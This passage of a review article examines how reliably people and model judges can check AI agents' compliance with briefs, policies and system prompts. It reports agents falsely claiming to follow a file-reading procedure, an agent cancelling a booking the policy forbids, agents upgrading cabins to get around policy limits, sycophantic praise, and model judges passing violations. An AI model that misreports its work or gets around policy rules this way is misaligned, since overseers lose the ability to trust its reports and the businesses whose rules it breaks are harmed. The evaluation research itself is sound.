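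The researchers controlled what the agent wrote so that every participant got correct code in two tasks, a silent defect in two and a visible failure in two. Code with a visible failure did not pass the check, and a comment beside the failure explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. In the billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, it merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended.

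Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from one in 12 for the timetable to nine in 12 for billing, so the average depends on the mix of defects. In four more tasks, participants recognised the defect but could not fix it, so 32 of 71 (45%) is the better measure of their judgment.

Participants' confidence differed little between tasks where they had fixed the defect and tasks where it remained. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, and their average rating in those tasks was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than in the tasks where they had fixed it.

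Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the work were more useful, at least for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they didn't. Neither difference proves that more effort helped people find the defects, because fixing a defect takes time and finding one may make people feel thorough.

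Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each of the 71 tasks:

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
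| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants mainly had difficulty choosing what to test. In the billing task, neither rerunning the example nor testing with a cancelled charge would expose the defect. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose it at once, because the total should be zero. When participants produced evidence of a defect, they understood it in 30 out of 35 cases.

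This experiment tests compliance as well as correctness, because the defects broke requirements in a written brief. But the participants had not written the brief, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. People checking work they need themselves might do better.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

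### People accept more easily than they reject

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten functions, each paired with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The programmers took each function to be correct and judged whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately. About half of the assertions did, and the rest would have raised an error on at least one correct result.

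The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The gap between these rates was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Of the people who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it kept duplicates from the first list.

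Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI proposes, or that finding an error may take more mental effort than confirming there is none. The timings fit the second explanation. Participants who rightly rejected an assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Hasty checking mostly leads people to accept faulty work, because someone who looks briefly and finds no error will accept it.

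These error rates would produce many wrong rejections in a typical compliance dataset, where most outputs comply. Suppose people judged 100 summaries, ten of which broke a rule, and made errors at the same rates as the programmers. They would miss about five of the ten bad summaries and reject about 23 of the 90 good ones, so fewer than one rejection in five would be correct. In practice, people who expected few failures would probably reject fewer summaries and miss more of the bad ones.

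The study tests correctness rather than compliance, but the programmers' task resembles judging compliance because it involves comparing one statement with another, part by part. In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. The easier assertions tended to be those they could compare with the function clause by clause. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 answers, and seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

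Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy, but Dissanayake and colleagues did. The result in *Looks Fine to Me* may be due to chance, because its groups of beginners and advanced programmers were small. Skill may also matter more when people have to design their own tests than when they mainly read a line of code.

### Judging conduct from text alone

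Shin's study, from May 2026, asks people about a process instruction, to open each file individually. The reference label comes from the log of the agent's tool calls. For a set of sessions, the verbal compliance rate is the share in which the agent's text claims that it follows the procedure, and the actual compliance rate is the share in which the log shows that it did. The Compliance Gap is the difference:

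gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

Under the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points between the two rates. A small gap is harder to interpret. If an agent falsely promised to follow the procedure in half of its sessions and followed it without saying so in the other half, both rates would be 50% and the gap would be zero. The gap also doesn't show which sessions contained a false claim, because it is calculated across all of them.

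None of the six models that Shin tested followed the file-reading procedure in any of the 60 default sessions, for which the paper gives the wording as "check these files". That result may not hold for clearly worded requests. When the wording was "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. Compliance also varied by task. The models recorded reasons for their decisions in 97% of the sessions that called for it, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%.

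Shin tested whether people could detect non-compliance by having ten volunteers without special expertise read the text from 29 items and sort them into genuine, partial and false compliance. One volunteer had information about the tool calls, so the main analysis excludes them. Agreement among the other nine was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.130. According to the logs, the agent had complied in 15 of the 29 items, and the majority of the nine identified none of them.

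Rejecting a compliant session is a false fail, but the danger the paper describes is a false pass, where a rater believes an agent that falsely claims to have followed a procedure. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the other 14 items, so we can't tell how often the volunteers believed a false claim. The result on the 15 compliant sessions doesn't settle this, because a rater who called every session false compliance would also identify none of them, yet would catch every false claim.

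Whether guessing could explain the result depends on what "majority" means. If it means the most common label, nine people choosing at random among three labels would get four or five of the 15 right on average, and the chance of getting none would be below 1%. That would suggest that the volunteers were systematically suspicious, perhaps because the categories had alerted them to false compliance. If "majority" means at least five of the nine, random choices would get about two right on average and none about one time in ten, so guessing would be a reasonable explanation.

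### How far the information argument reaches

Shin's claim that no judge, "present or future", can detect the gap from text alone rests on the data processing inequality. The theorem concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let B be the agent's conduct, Y the text it produced, and V a verdict that a judge reaches from the text alone. The theorem then states:

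I(B; V) ≤ I(B; Y)

The verdict cannot contain more information about the conduct than the text does. A more careful reader or a better model can use more of that information but cannot add to it.

This is only an upper bound, so the text may still carry information. Suppose that an agent complies in half of its sessions, and that a planted oddity in one complaint appears in 90% of the summaries from compliant sessions but only 10% of the others. The text then carries about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell every time whether the agent complied. A judge who looks for the oddity is right 90% of the time. If the oddity appeared equally often in summaries from both kinds of session, it would not help the judge. The bound holds in both cases, so it does not establish which is closer to real agents.

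To get from the bound to undetectability, Shin's proof defines the gap differently, as a residual:

residual = B − E[B | Y]

The residual is the agent's actual conduct minus the best prediction of it from the text. Count compliance as 1 and non-compliance as 0, and suppose that agents comply in 80% of sessions with a certain kind of summary. The prediction is then 0.8, so the residual is 0.2 if the agent complied and −0.8 if it did not. The proof shows that no reader can tell from such a summary which of the two applies, but a reader who calls all of these sessions compliant is right 80% of the time. By definition, the text does not predict the residual, but the proof does not show how large the residual is.

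The proof also assumes that the residual is statistically independent of the text, which is a strong assumption for yes-or-no verdicts. If another kind of summary comes from compliant sessions 30% of the time, its residuals are 0.7 and −0.3 instead of 0.2 and −0.8, so the residual depends on the text. Independence holds only if every text implies the same probability of compliance, which makes the proof circular, or if every text settles the question completely, which leaves nothing to detect. Shin defends the assumption by saying that in the study's data the agents' shortcuts did not vary with what they promised, but an observation about those sessions cannot support a claim about all future judges.

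Shin also gave the 29 items to six language models that saw only the text. They chose the right category 40% to 53% of the time on average, and the best score was 60%. The paper compares these scores with the 33% expected from random guessing among three categories. If that is the right comparison, the models got some information about conduct from the text, which is consistent with the inequality but not with the claim that the gap is undetectable.

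However, a judge who labelled every item compliant would be right on 15 of 29, or 52%. Most of the models scored no better than that, and the best was ahead by only two or three items. With so few items, the scores cannot show whether the text contains a little information about conduct or none.

The study has one author, and its main analysis uses nine volunteer raters. Its models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the best of late 2026. All nine people rated the same 29 items, so the 261 ratings that Shin argues give the study ample statistical power are not independent observations. Shin acknowledges that expert raters might do better. The study's advice to keep logs and show them to judges is still sensible, because a log records what a judge would otherwise have to infer.

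### Assertive wording and stated answers

Even when a text gives judges enough information, its style can mislead them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with models such as Llama 2. They used hidden instructions to make the models write authoritatively or cautiously, and had crowd workers mark the responses for several types of error. To estimate the true error rates, they labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves.

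The crowd workers missed false statements and places where a response misrepresented the request, and they missed more of them when the response was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing and admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased, but they had checked the facts more carefully than a crowd worker is likely to.

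Assertiveness had no significant effect on judgments of whether a response broke a formatting or length requirement in the prompt, the category closest to compliance. Readers can see whether a response is a numbered list, whatever its tone. But to find out whether a summary has changed a fact, they have to check the source, and confident wording may make that seem unnecessary. If so, tone should affect judgments of whether a response followed "mention only complaints that are in the folder" more than judgments of whether it followed "no more than 200 words".

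General impressions also affected specific judgments. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The crowd workers correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although answering a different prompt does not make a response either of those things. Their formatting judgments did not change.

A model's stated answer can also influence judges. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but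 not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who found support for one of the model's claims may have treated it as support for the conclusion.

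That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. Participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so they did respond to some of the evidence against it. Misleading sources could also have raised their confidence in wrong answers. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer also averaged 73%, but the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

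### Which results concern compliance

The judges in these five studies answered different questions:

| Study | Question for the judges | Source of the right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Does the code meet the brief? | planted defects | compliance and correctness |
| Shin | Did the agent follow the procedure? | log of actions | compliance |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Does the assertion fit the function? | the function's behaviour | correctness |
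| Hosking and colleagues | Does the response contain this type of error? | researchers' labels | mostly correctness, but compliance for format and length |
| Recchia and colleagues | Which answer is correct? | subject experts | correctness |

Findings about how well people judge correctness are most likely to apply to judging compliance when both take the same kind of work. To check that a summary mentions only complaints in the folder, people have to compare each statement with a source, much as the programmers compared assertions with functions. They would probably also accept too many bad summaries and feel equally sure of their verdicts. We have less reason to expect this with a word limit, which anyone can check by counting.

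For process instructions, the agent's own report has the same role as the model's stated answer. An office manager who believes the report "I opened each complaint individually" may take accurate details in the summary as confirmation, although a script could have produced them. None of these studies tested this directly. The volunteers in Shin's study tended to make the opposite error, rejecting sessions in which the agent had complied, so which error judges make may depend on what they have come to expect.

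### Practice, checking aids and time

Practice and feedback may help people find defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They went beyond the required check about as often as before, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results more often. Every participant saw the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. One participant had felt sure of all three tasks, and said that failing one had made the questions seem like traps.

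A visible failure may help people catch silent defects only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The researchers call this suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

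Explanations did not help the programmers who judged assertions. Kaufman and colleagues put a plain-language comment beside most of the assertions and varied how accurate the comments were. Comments that described the assertion exactly did not significantly improve the programmers' judgments compared with no comment. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were correct 54% of the time, against 63% with no comment, although that difference could be due to chance. These incomplete comments raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

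Recchia and colleagues tried a different aid. Half of their 106 freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to investigate when checking its answer. This group scored 73%, and the group without the list scored 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might still help.

In an earlier and more promising experiment in the same paper, 192 people answered questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. A similar experiment on instruction following would show judges the strongest argument that an output broke a constraint alongside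 the strongest argument that it complied.

None of these experiments assigned people different amounts of time, so they cannot show how much a deadline harms judgment. Recchia and colleagues let their second wave of freelancers research for more than 20 minutes and paid them 15 dollars for each correct answer. Few took the extra time, and the freelancers still became more confident in the model's wrong answers.

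## Audits of transcripts: checking agents against policies and system prompts

Transcript audits use records of an agent's conversations with real or simulated users. Nobody planted the mistakes, so the researchers don't know beforehand how many there are or where. The log records what the agent did, but people have to decide whether its policy or system prompt allowed it. Their decisions serve as the reference labels, so an audit can be no more reliable than their reading of the policy.

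### Why a policy is harder to judge than a constraint

Many audits use tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent does customer service for an invented airline, shop or phone company. The agent talks to a simulated customer and reads and changes a database, and it must follow a written policy. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the airline policy from an earlier version of the benchmark. Under that policy, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. It must also make only one tool call at a time, give no "subjective recommendations or comments", and deny requests that break the policy.

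Even these short clauses require interpretation. In one conversation, an agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and told the customer that her itinerary now made more sense. AgentPex, a model-based auditing tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), flagged the remark as a subjective comment, though many people would call it ordinary courtesy. From the material for that task, the tool also extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. A person auditing by hand has to keep a similar number of rules in mind while reading dozens of steps.

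The judge also has to work out what the agent should have done. A 200-word limit applies to every summary, but whether an airline agent may cancel a booking depends on facts such as the fare and the timing, which the judge has to find in the transcript. A judge who understands the policy but misses one of those facts can still reach the wrong verdict.

Policies rarely explain how to treat a mistake that the agent later corrects, such as quoting the wrong fee but fixing it before charging anyone. Annotators have to decide such questions of timing themselves, and may decide differently from the researchers. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowd workers read conversations between two AI agents and answered questions such as whether one agent had offered to change its proposal. The study's automatic scorer counted an offer made at any point, but the workers stopped counting offers once the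 other agent had rejected the proposal. On the 53 transcripts that two workers rated, they gave the same yes-or-no answers 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27.

Some policies don't determine an answer. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds test cases around unclear passages in Amazon's return policy, such as the condition that items be "unused". For ten return requests, experts marked which of seven outcomes an agent might plausibly choose. Each request had about four plausible outcomes on average, and the experts marked exactly the same set for only one of the ten. When experts rated whole conversations from 1 to 5, they gave the same rating 23% of the time and came within one point 72% of the time. Two people picking ratings at random would do so 20% and 52% of the time. Borkakoty and colleagues chose these cases for their ambiguity, so ordinary requests should produce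 more agreement.

### Two annotators, 120 episodes and three questions

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured agreement on more typical cases. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025, repeatedly attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, producing 2,160 conversations. Two annotators independently labelled 120 of these by answering three yes-or-no questions about each. They saw the policy, the full transcript and every change to the database, but not the model's name or any automatic evaluator's verdict.

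| Question | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly, or rightly refuse it? | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (first round) | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (second round) | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Did the agent change the database when it should, and only then? | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

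Policy compliance was the hardest question. After the first round, the annotators met once, following a procedure that Im had fixed in advance, and narrowed the criterion to final outcomes, so that an episode counted as compliant if its end state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Each annotator then relabelled all 120 episodes alone. Agreement rose by nine points, but kappa did not change. Both annotators now labelled more episodes compliant, and kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is higher when most labels are the same.

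The low kappa still reflects real disagreement. The published figures imply that in the second round one annotator flagged 20 episodes as violations and the other flagged 37, with only 13 in common, even though both had the same policy and transcripts and had just discussed the criterion. By contrast, Glass and Miron's annotators, who had one narrow question and a codebook, rarely disagreed.

The narrower criterion also changed what the annotators were measuring. The airline policy contains process instructions, such as getting an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. An agent that skips this step can still leave the database in a state that the policy allows, and annotators who judge by final outcomes have little reason to mark it down. Agreement may have improved in the second round partly because annotators no longer had to answer some of the harder questions.

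The annotators settled their remaining disagreements in a meeting, and the final labels contain 37 policy violations. Assuming they didn't change the labels they already agreed on, 24 of those 37 were episodes that one of them had originally passed. One of the annotators was Im, who had designed the study and written its evaluators, and the other worked at the same company. Hiding the automatic verdicts from them reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, since Im knew what the study was testing. Im repeated the analysis using only the labels the two had agreed on independently. The main results for task handling and database changes held, but the ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, and Im makes no claim about which evaluator judges compliance best.

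Labels like these also depend on whether the annotators see the whole record. Before labelling began, Im found that the files prepared for the annotators cut off long results from the agent's tools, and regenerated them all. The same kind of fault had already affected the experiment's automatic gate, which was meant to block improper changes by agents. In one retail episode, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The software had cut the record at character 800, and the status appeared at character 950. A person reading the shortened record could easily have made the same mistake.

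### Three verdicts on one forbidden cancellation

In one airline episode, the customer asks the agent for a cancellation that the policy does not allow. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. No technical safeguard prevents this, and the policy document states that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules (*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 2026).

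Im compared three main ways of scoring such an episode. Final-state scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the database at the end with a correct version prepared in advance. The reservation should still be active, so the episode fails, though the score does not show why. The second method uses a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the transcript without the correct answer. In the transcript the customer asks for something and gets it, so the judge passes the episode. The third method, a simple rule that uses no language model, checks whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) and whether one took place. Here a write took place when the task called for none, so the rule reports a forbidden write.

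The table below shows how often each method matched the final human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last row is a baseline that marks every episode as a pass.

| Method | Verdict on the cancellation | Match on task handling | Match on policy compliance | Forbidden writes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | fail | 82% | 65% | 0 of 11 |
| Model judge | pass | 58% | 67% | 11 of 11 |
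| Check for unexpected writes | fail | 77% | 60% | 0 of 11 |
| Pass everything | pass | 57% | 69% | 11 of 11 |

Im gives the model judge's false-pass rate on task handling as 39.9% of all episodes, not just of those that should have failed. People judged that about 43% of episodes failed on this question, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the episodes it should have rejected. That made it barely more useful than passing everything. When it judged an episode twice, it gave the same answer 98% of the time, so a team that tested only for consistency would have thought it an excellent judge.

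People found 11 forbidden writes among the 120 episodes, and the judge passed all of them, even when Im added the policy to its prompt. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that people had found correct on all three questions, up from 11 without it. The policy made the stronger model stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones.

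The unexpected-write check caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it was bound to, because Im defined a forbidden write as one that the annotators judged wrong in a task that called for no write. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the decision about changing the database to be wrong. Final-state scoring caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, the unexpected-write check caught 24 and the GPT-4.1 mini judge caught eight. In most of the episodes that the check missed, a write was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong, for example by changing the wrong item.

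None of the three methods matched the human labels on policy compliance as often as a rule that calls every episode compliant, which was right 68.8% of the time. This is partly because most episodes did comply, which favours a lenient rule. Uncertainty in the labels may also contribute, since two careful readers agreed on only 74% of episodes. Some of an evaluator's apparent errors will therefore be episodes that could have been labelled either way.

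Final-state scoring and the unexpected-write check both need information prepared for each task, which a company usually doesn't have for its live conversations. Im suggests that companies could specify whether a write should follow each type of request. That may work for simple requests, but it would not settle the cancellation case. The policy allows some cancellations and forbids others, so someone would have to apply the policy first to know whether a write was due.

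### What a correct final state can hide

Final-state scoring can also pass an agent that reached the right result improperly. An agent that cancels a booking without checking whether the customer is eligible will sometimes be right by luck, and the final database will be the same as if it had checked. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts the writes in successful episodes that the agent made without first looking up information the policy required it to check. For a standard agent, these were 25.4% of writes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks.

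Sharma and colleagues used their tool on 58 episodes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had earned a perfect score. The tool reported at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. Across all of this model's episodes, most of the reported violations were cases where the agent wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the policy forbids but few customers would mind. For another model, o4-mini, the tool reported seven cases in which the agent changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. A simple count gives both kinds of violation equal weight, although a company would consider the unverified account changes more serious.

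Agents can also comply with each clause of a policy and still defeat its purpose. *Soteria* (2026) describes a case in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An agent based on GPT-5.4 mini upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. Final-state scoring gave the agent full credit because the cancellations matched the expected outcome. *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation because the policy did not permit this workaround.

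Claude Opus 4.5 used a similar trick in another airline task. The policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but allows passengers to change cabin, so the model upgraded the passenger first and then changed the flight. It failed the task because the correct response under the benchmark was a refusal. Anthropic, which makes the model, wrote that it had "failed" the test as written but had found "a better solution for the user". According to the company's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model stopped doing this once the policy included a statement that it was intended to rule out every way of modifying these flights.

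The two verdicts differ mainly over whose purpose counts. A judge who applies the policy literally can pass the upgrade, because every step was allowed. A judge who asks what the airline wanted will probably fail it, and one who asks what the customer wanted may prefer it to a refusal. When an instruction comes from one person and the work is for another, as in most customer service, annotators told to "consider the purpose" also need to know whose purpose to consider.

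### A reflection agent checked against its system prompt

A database can't show whether an agent was too agreeable or was willing to challenge the user. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited instructions about such behavior in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper written for a 2027 conference. They studied a GPT-4o agent that had guided 185 people through several days of reflection on their careers. The conversations took place in 2025 and contained 17,930 turns, about half of them the agent's.

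Nepal and colleagues wrote a codebook that defined nine things an agent's turn might do, such as asking an open question, giving advice, praising the participant or challenging a plan. Two people practised on 40 turns and then independently coded 100 of the agent's turns and 100 of the participants'. Their kappa was at least 0.65 on ten of the twelve categories used across both kinds of turn. The turns they agreed on became the answer key for testing four language models. The team had decided in advance to accept a model for a category only if its agreement with the key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro qualified for ten categories and Claude Sonnet 5 for the other two, including the one for challenging a plan. These two models then coded the whole set.

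This validation is more careful than most studies attempt, but it makes the models look slightly more accurate than they are, because the answer key leaves out the turns on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the harder ones. On praise, for example, the two people had a kappa of 0.72 with each other, while the chosen model had a kappa of 0.95 with the key.

The conversations came from two studies, and the researchers rewrote the system prompt in between. The table compares each prompt's instructions with what the agent did.

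| Behaviour | First prompt | What happened | Second prompt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | keep replies concise | 24% of replies had at most two sentences | one or two sentences | 72% of replies had at most two |
| Praise | do not overdo it | in 84% of turns | do not validate everything automatically | in 52% of turns |
| Challenge | not mentioned | in 1.1% of turns | ask gently challenging questions | in 1.2% of turns |
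| Advice | offer suggestions | in 20% of turns | not mentioned | in 8% of turns |
| Several questions at once | ask one at a time | in 39% of turns | no stated limit | in 42% of turns |

The agent largely kept to the length limit in the second prompt, although the share of replies that complied fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. It delivered the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that a reader could check by counting or matching text, and none of the rules about manner. They add that it also broke some rules that were easy to check. The first prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time and to collect at least 15 responses per session, but it often asked several questions at once, and only 7% of sessions reached 15 responses.

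Whether the agent broke the rule about praise depends on how one reads it. The second prompt told it not to "automatically validate everything the user says", and an agent could praise half of what users say and still be selective. Nepal and colleagues therefore checked whether the praise depended on what the participant had just said. Praise followed between 48% and 57% of turns in which people explored an option, described an obstacle, changed their mind or typed a minimal answer, and 67% of turns in which they committed to something. The praise was therefore not very selective, which supports the team's view that the agent broke the rule. However, the coding was broad enough to count brief openers such as "Great". In the sample that people coded, these made up about 40% of the praise, and without them the agent praised participants in about a third of its turns.

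The figure for challenge is less certain. A turn counted as a challenge only if the agent raised a doubt that the participant had not already mentioned, and the two coders agreed least on this category (kappa 0.34). They gave the same label to 93 of the 100 turns, but judging from their agreement figures, one coder marked about nine turns as challenges and the other about two. The answer key must therefore have contained only a few challenges on which to test Claude Sonnet 5, and the other three models did poorly on the category. But even nine turns in 100 would be few for an agent prompted to ask challenging questions, so the conclusion that it seldom challenged anyone is safer than the exact rate.

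The rate of challenge was about 1% with or without the instruction to challenge, but this doesn't show that the instruction had no effect, because the two studies differed in other ways. Participants in the first study were students in one metropolitan area, while those in the second were a national sample recruited online several months later. The second prompt also gave the agent a different role, shorter replies and a different way to end each session. Shorter replies leave less room for a challenge, so the new instruction might have had a small effect that another change cancelled out. Nepal and colleagues call the differences between the studies descriptive for this reason. Only an ablation experiment could isolate the effect of the new instruction.

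Participants in both studies also completed surveys, which let the team test whether the agent's behaviour had helped them. In the second study, people whom the agent pressed more often to make a decision reported more doubt about their career plans at the end. An auditor checking only for compliance would have had no reason to object, because the prompt's scripted activities called for those decisions. The amount of praise, which the prompt tried to limit, had no detectable link to any outcome. The result on doubt was the only one of 32 such tests that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It still needs an experiment to confirm it, because indecisive people may have led the agent to ask again.

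### Reviewing only the errors that a model flags

Reading whole transcripts is slow, so some researchers have a model look for errors first and ask people to review only what it flags. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, did this for agents in retail customer service and data analysis. Three model judges checked each step an agent took and explained any error they found. Data scientists with more than ten years' experience then decided whether each flag was right, was in the right place but gave a poor reason, or should not have been there. Three of them labelled the same 15 transcripts and agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Even with the flags, they took 20 to 30 minutes over each transcript.

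| Judge | Steps flagged | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | Not an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 250 | 112 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 157 | 109 | 187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 | 68 | 32 |

These labels measure precision, the share of a judge's flags that point to a real error. If a flag in the right place counts even when its reason is poor, Qwen3's precision was 87%, compared with 84% for GPT-OSS with high reasoning. But a judge can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious problems, and Qwen3 flagged only 216 real errors, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS.

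The labels cannot measure recall, the share of all real errors that a judge finds, because nobody searched the steps that no judge flagged. GPT-OSS with high reasoning would have found about nine in ten of the errors if the transcripts contained 400, but little more than a third if they contained 1,000, and its precision would be 84% in both cases. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset measures only precision, and say they chose this design to keep the annotators' work manageable. The precision figures may also be somewhat too high, because annotators read the judge's complaint before deciding whether it was right. The complaint may have swayed them, as the model's answers swayed people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

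A low-effort way to estimate what a judge misses is to have people also read a random sample of what it passed, as Glass and Miron did. Sharma and colleagues had people check 15 of their tool's verdicts on the agent's output. None of the 13 reported violations was a false alarm, but only two of the verdicts were passes, so the check provides almost no evidence about missed violations.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) shows how many violations people can miss if they review only the runs that models flag. Two people labelled 30 runs from ClawsBench, a benchmark for agents, and agreed on 27 of them (kappa 0.52). Their final labels included five violations. A committee of three recent models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, matched the final labels on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations. These figures imply that the committee flagged three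 runs, two of them wrongly, so someone who reviewed only those three would have missed the other four violations.

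## Scoring an agent's decisions against the user's own choices

An audit needs a written policy, but many instructions describe a person's own preferences. The natural reference label is then what that person would have chosen. In a choice experiment, a user writes instructions for an agent, and the user and the agent then decide the same new cases independently. The match rate is the share of cases on which they agree. This method works even when no answer is right for everyone, unlike scoring by final state or by task requirements.

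### Counting matches

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Take the safer gamble unless the riskier one pays much more on average." The agent and the user then each choose one gamble from each of 13 new pairs. S stands for the safer gamble and R for the riskier one.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | S | S | R | S | R | S | S | R | S | S | R | S | S |
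| Agent | S | S | R | S | S | S | R | R | S | R | S | S | S |
| Match | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

match rate = matching decisions / all decisions = 9 / 13 = 69%

An agent that ignored the instruction and always chose the safer gamble would also score 69%, because the user chose it nine times. But kappa is 0.28 for the agent in the table and 0 for the one that always plays safe. Researchers can also compare the agent with one that received no instructions to see how much the instructions contributed.

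A score from 13 choices is also imprecise. An agent with a 70% chance of matching on each pair would get 6 to 12 matches in 97% of such tests. One user's match rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the agent is, and studies rely on averages over many users.

### Written instructions against past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran this kind of experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Participants first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar problems, and they could consult their earlier choices while writing. The researchers built two agents for each person with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. One agent received the person's 13 choices, and the other received only the written instructions. The person and both agents then chose between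 the lotteries in 13 new pairs.

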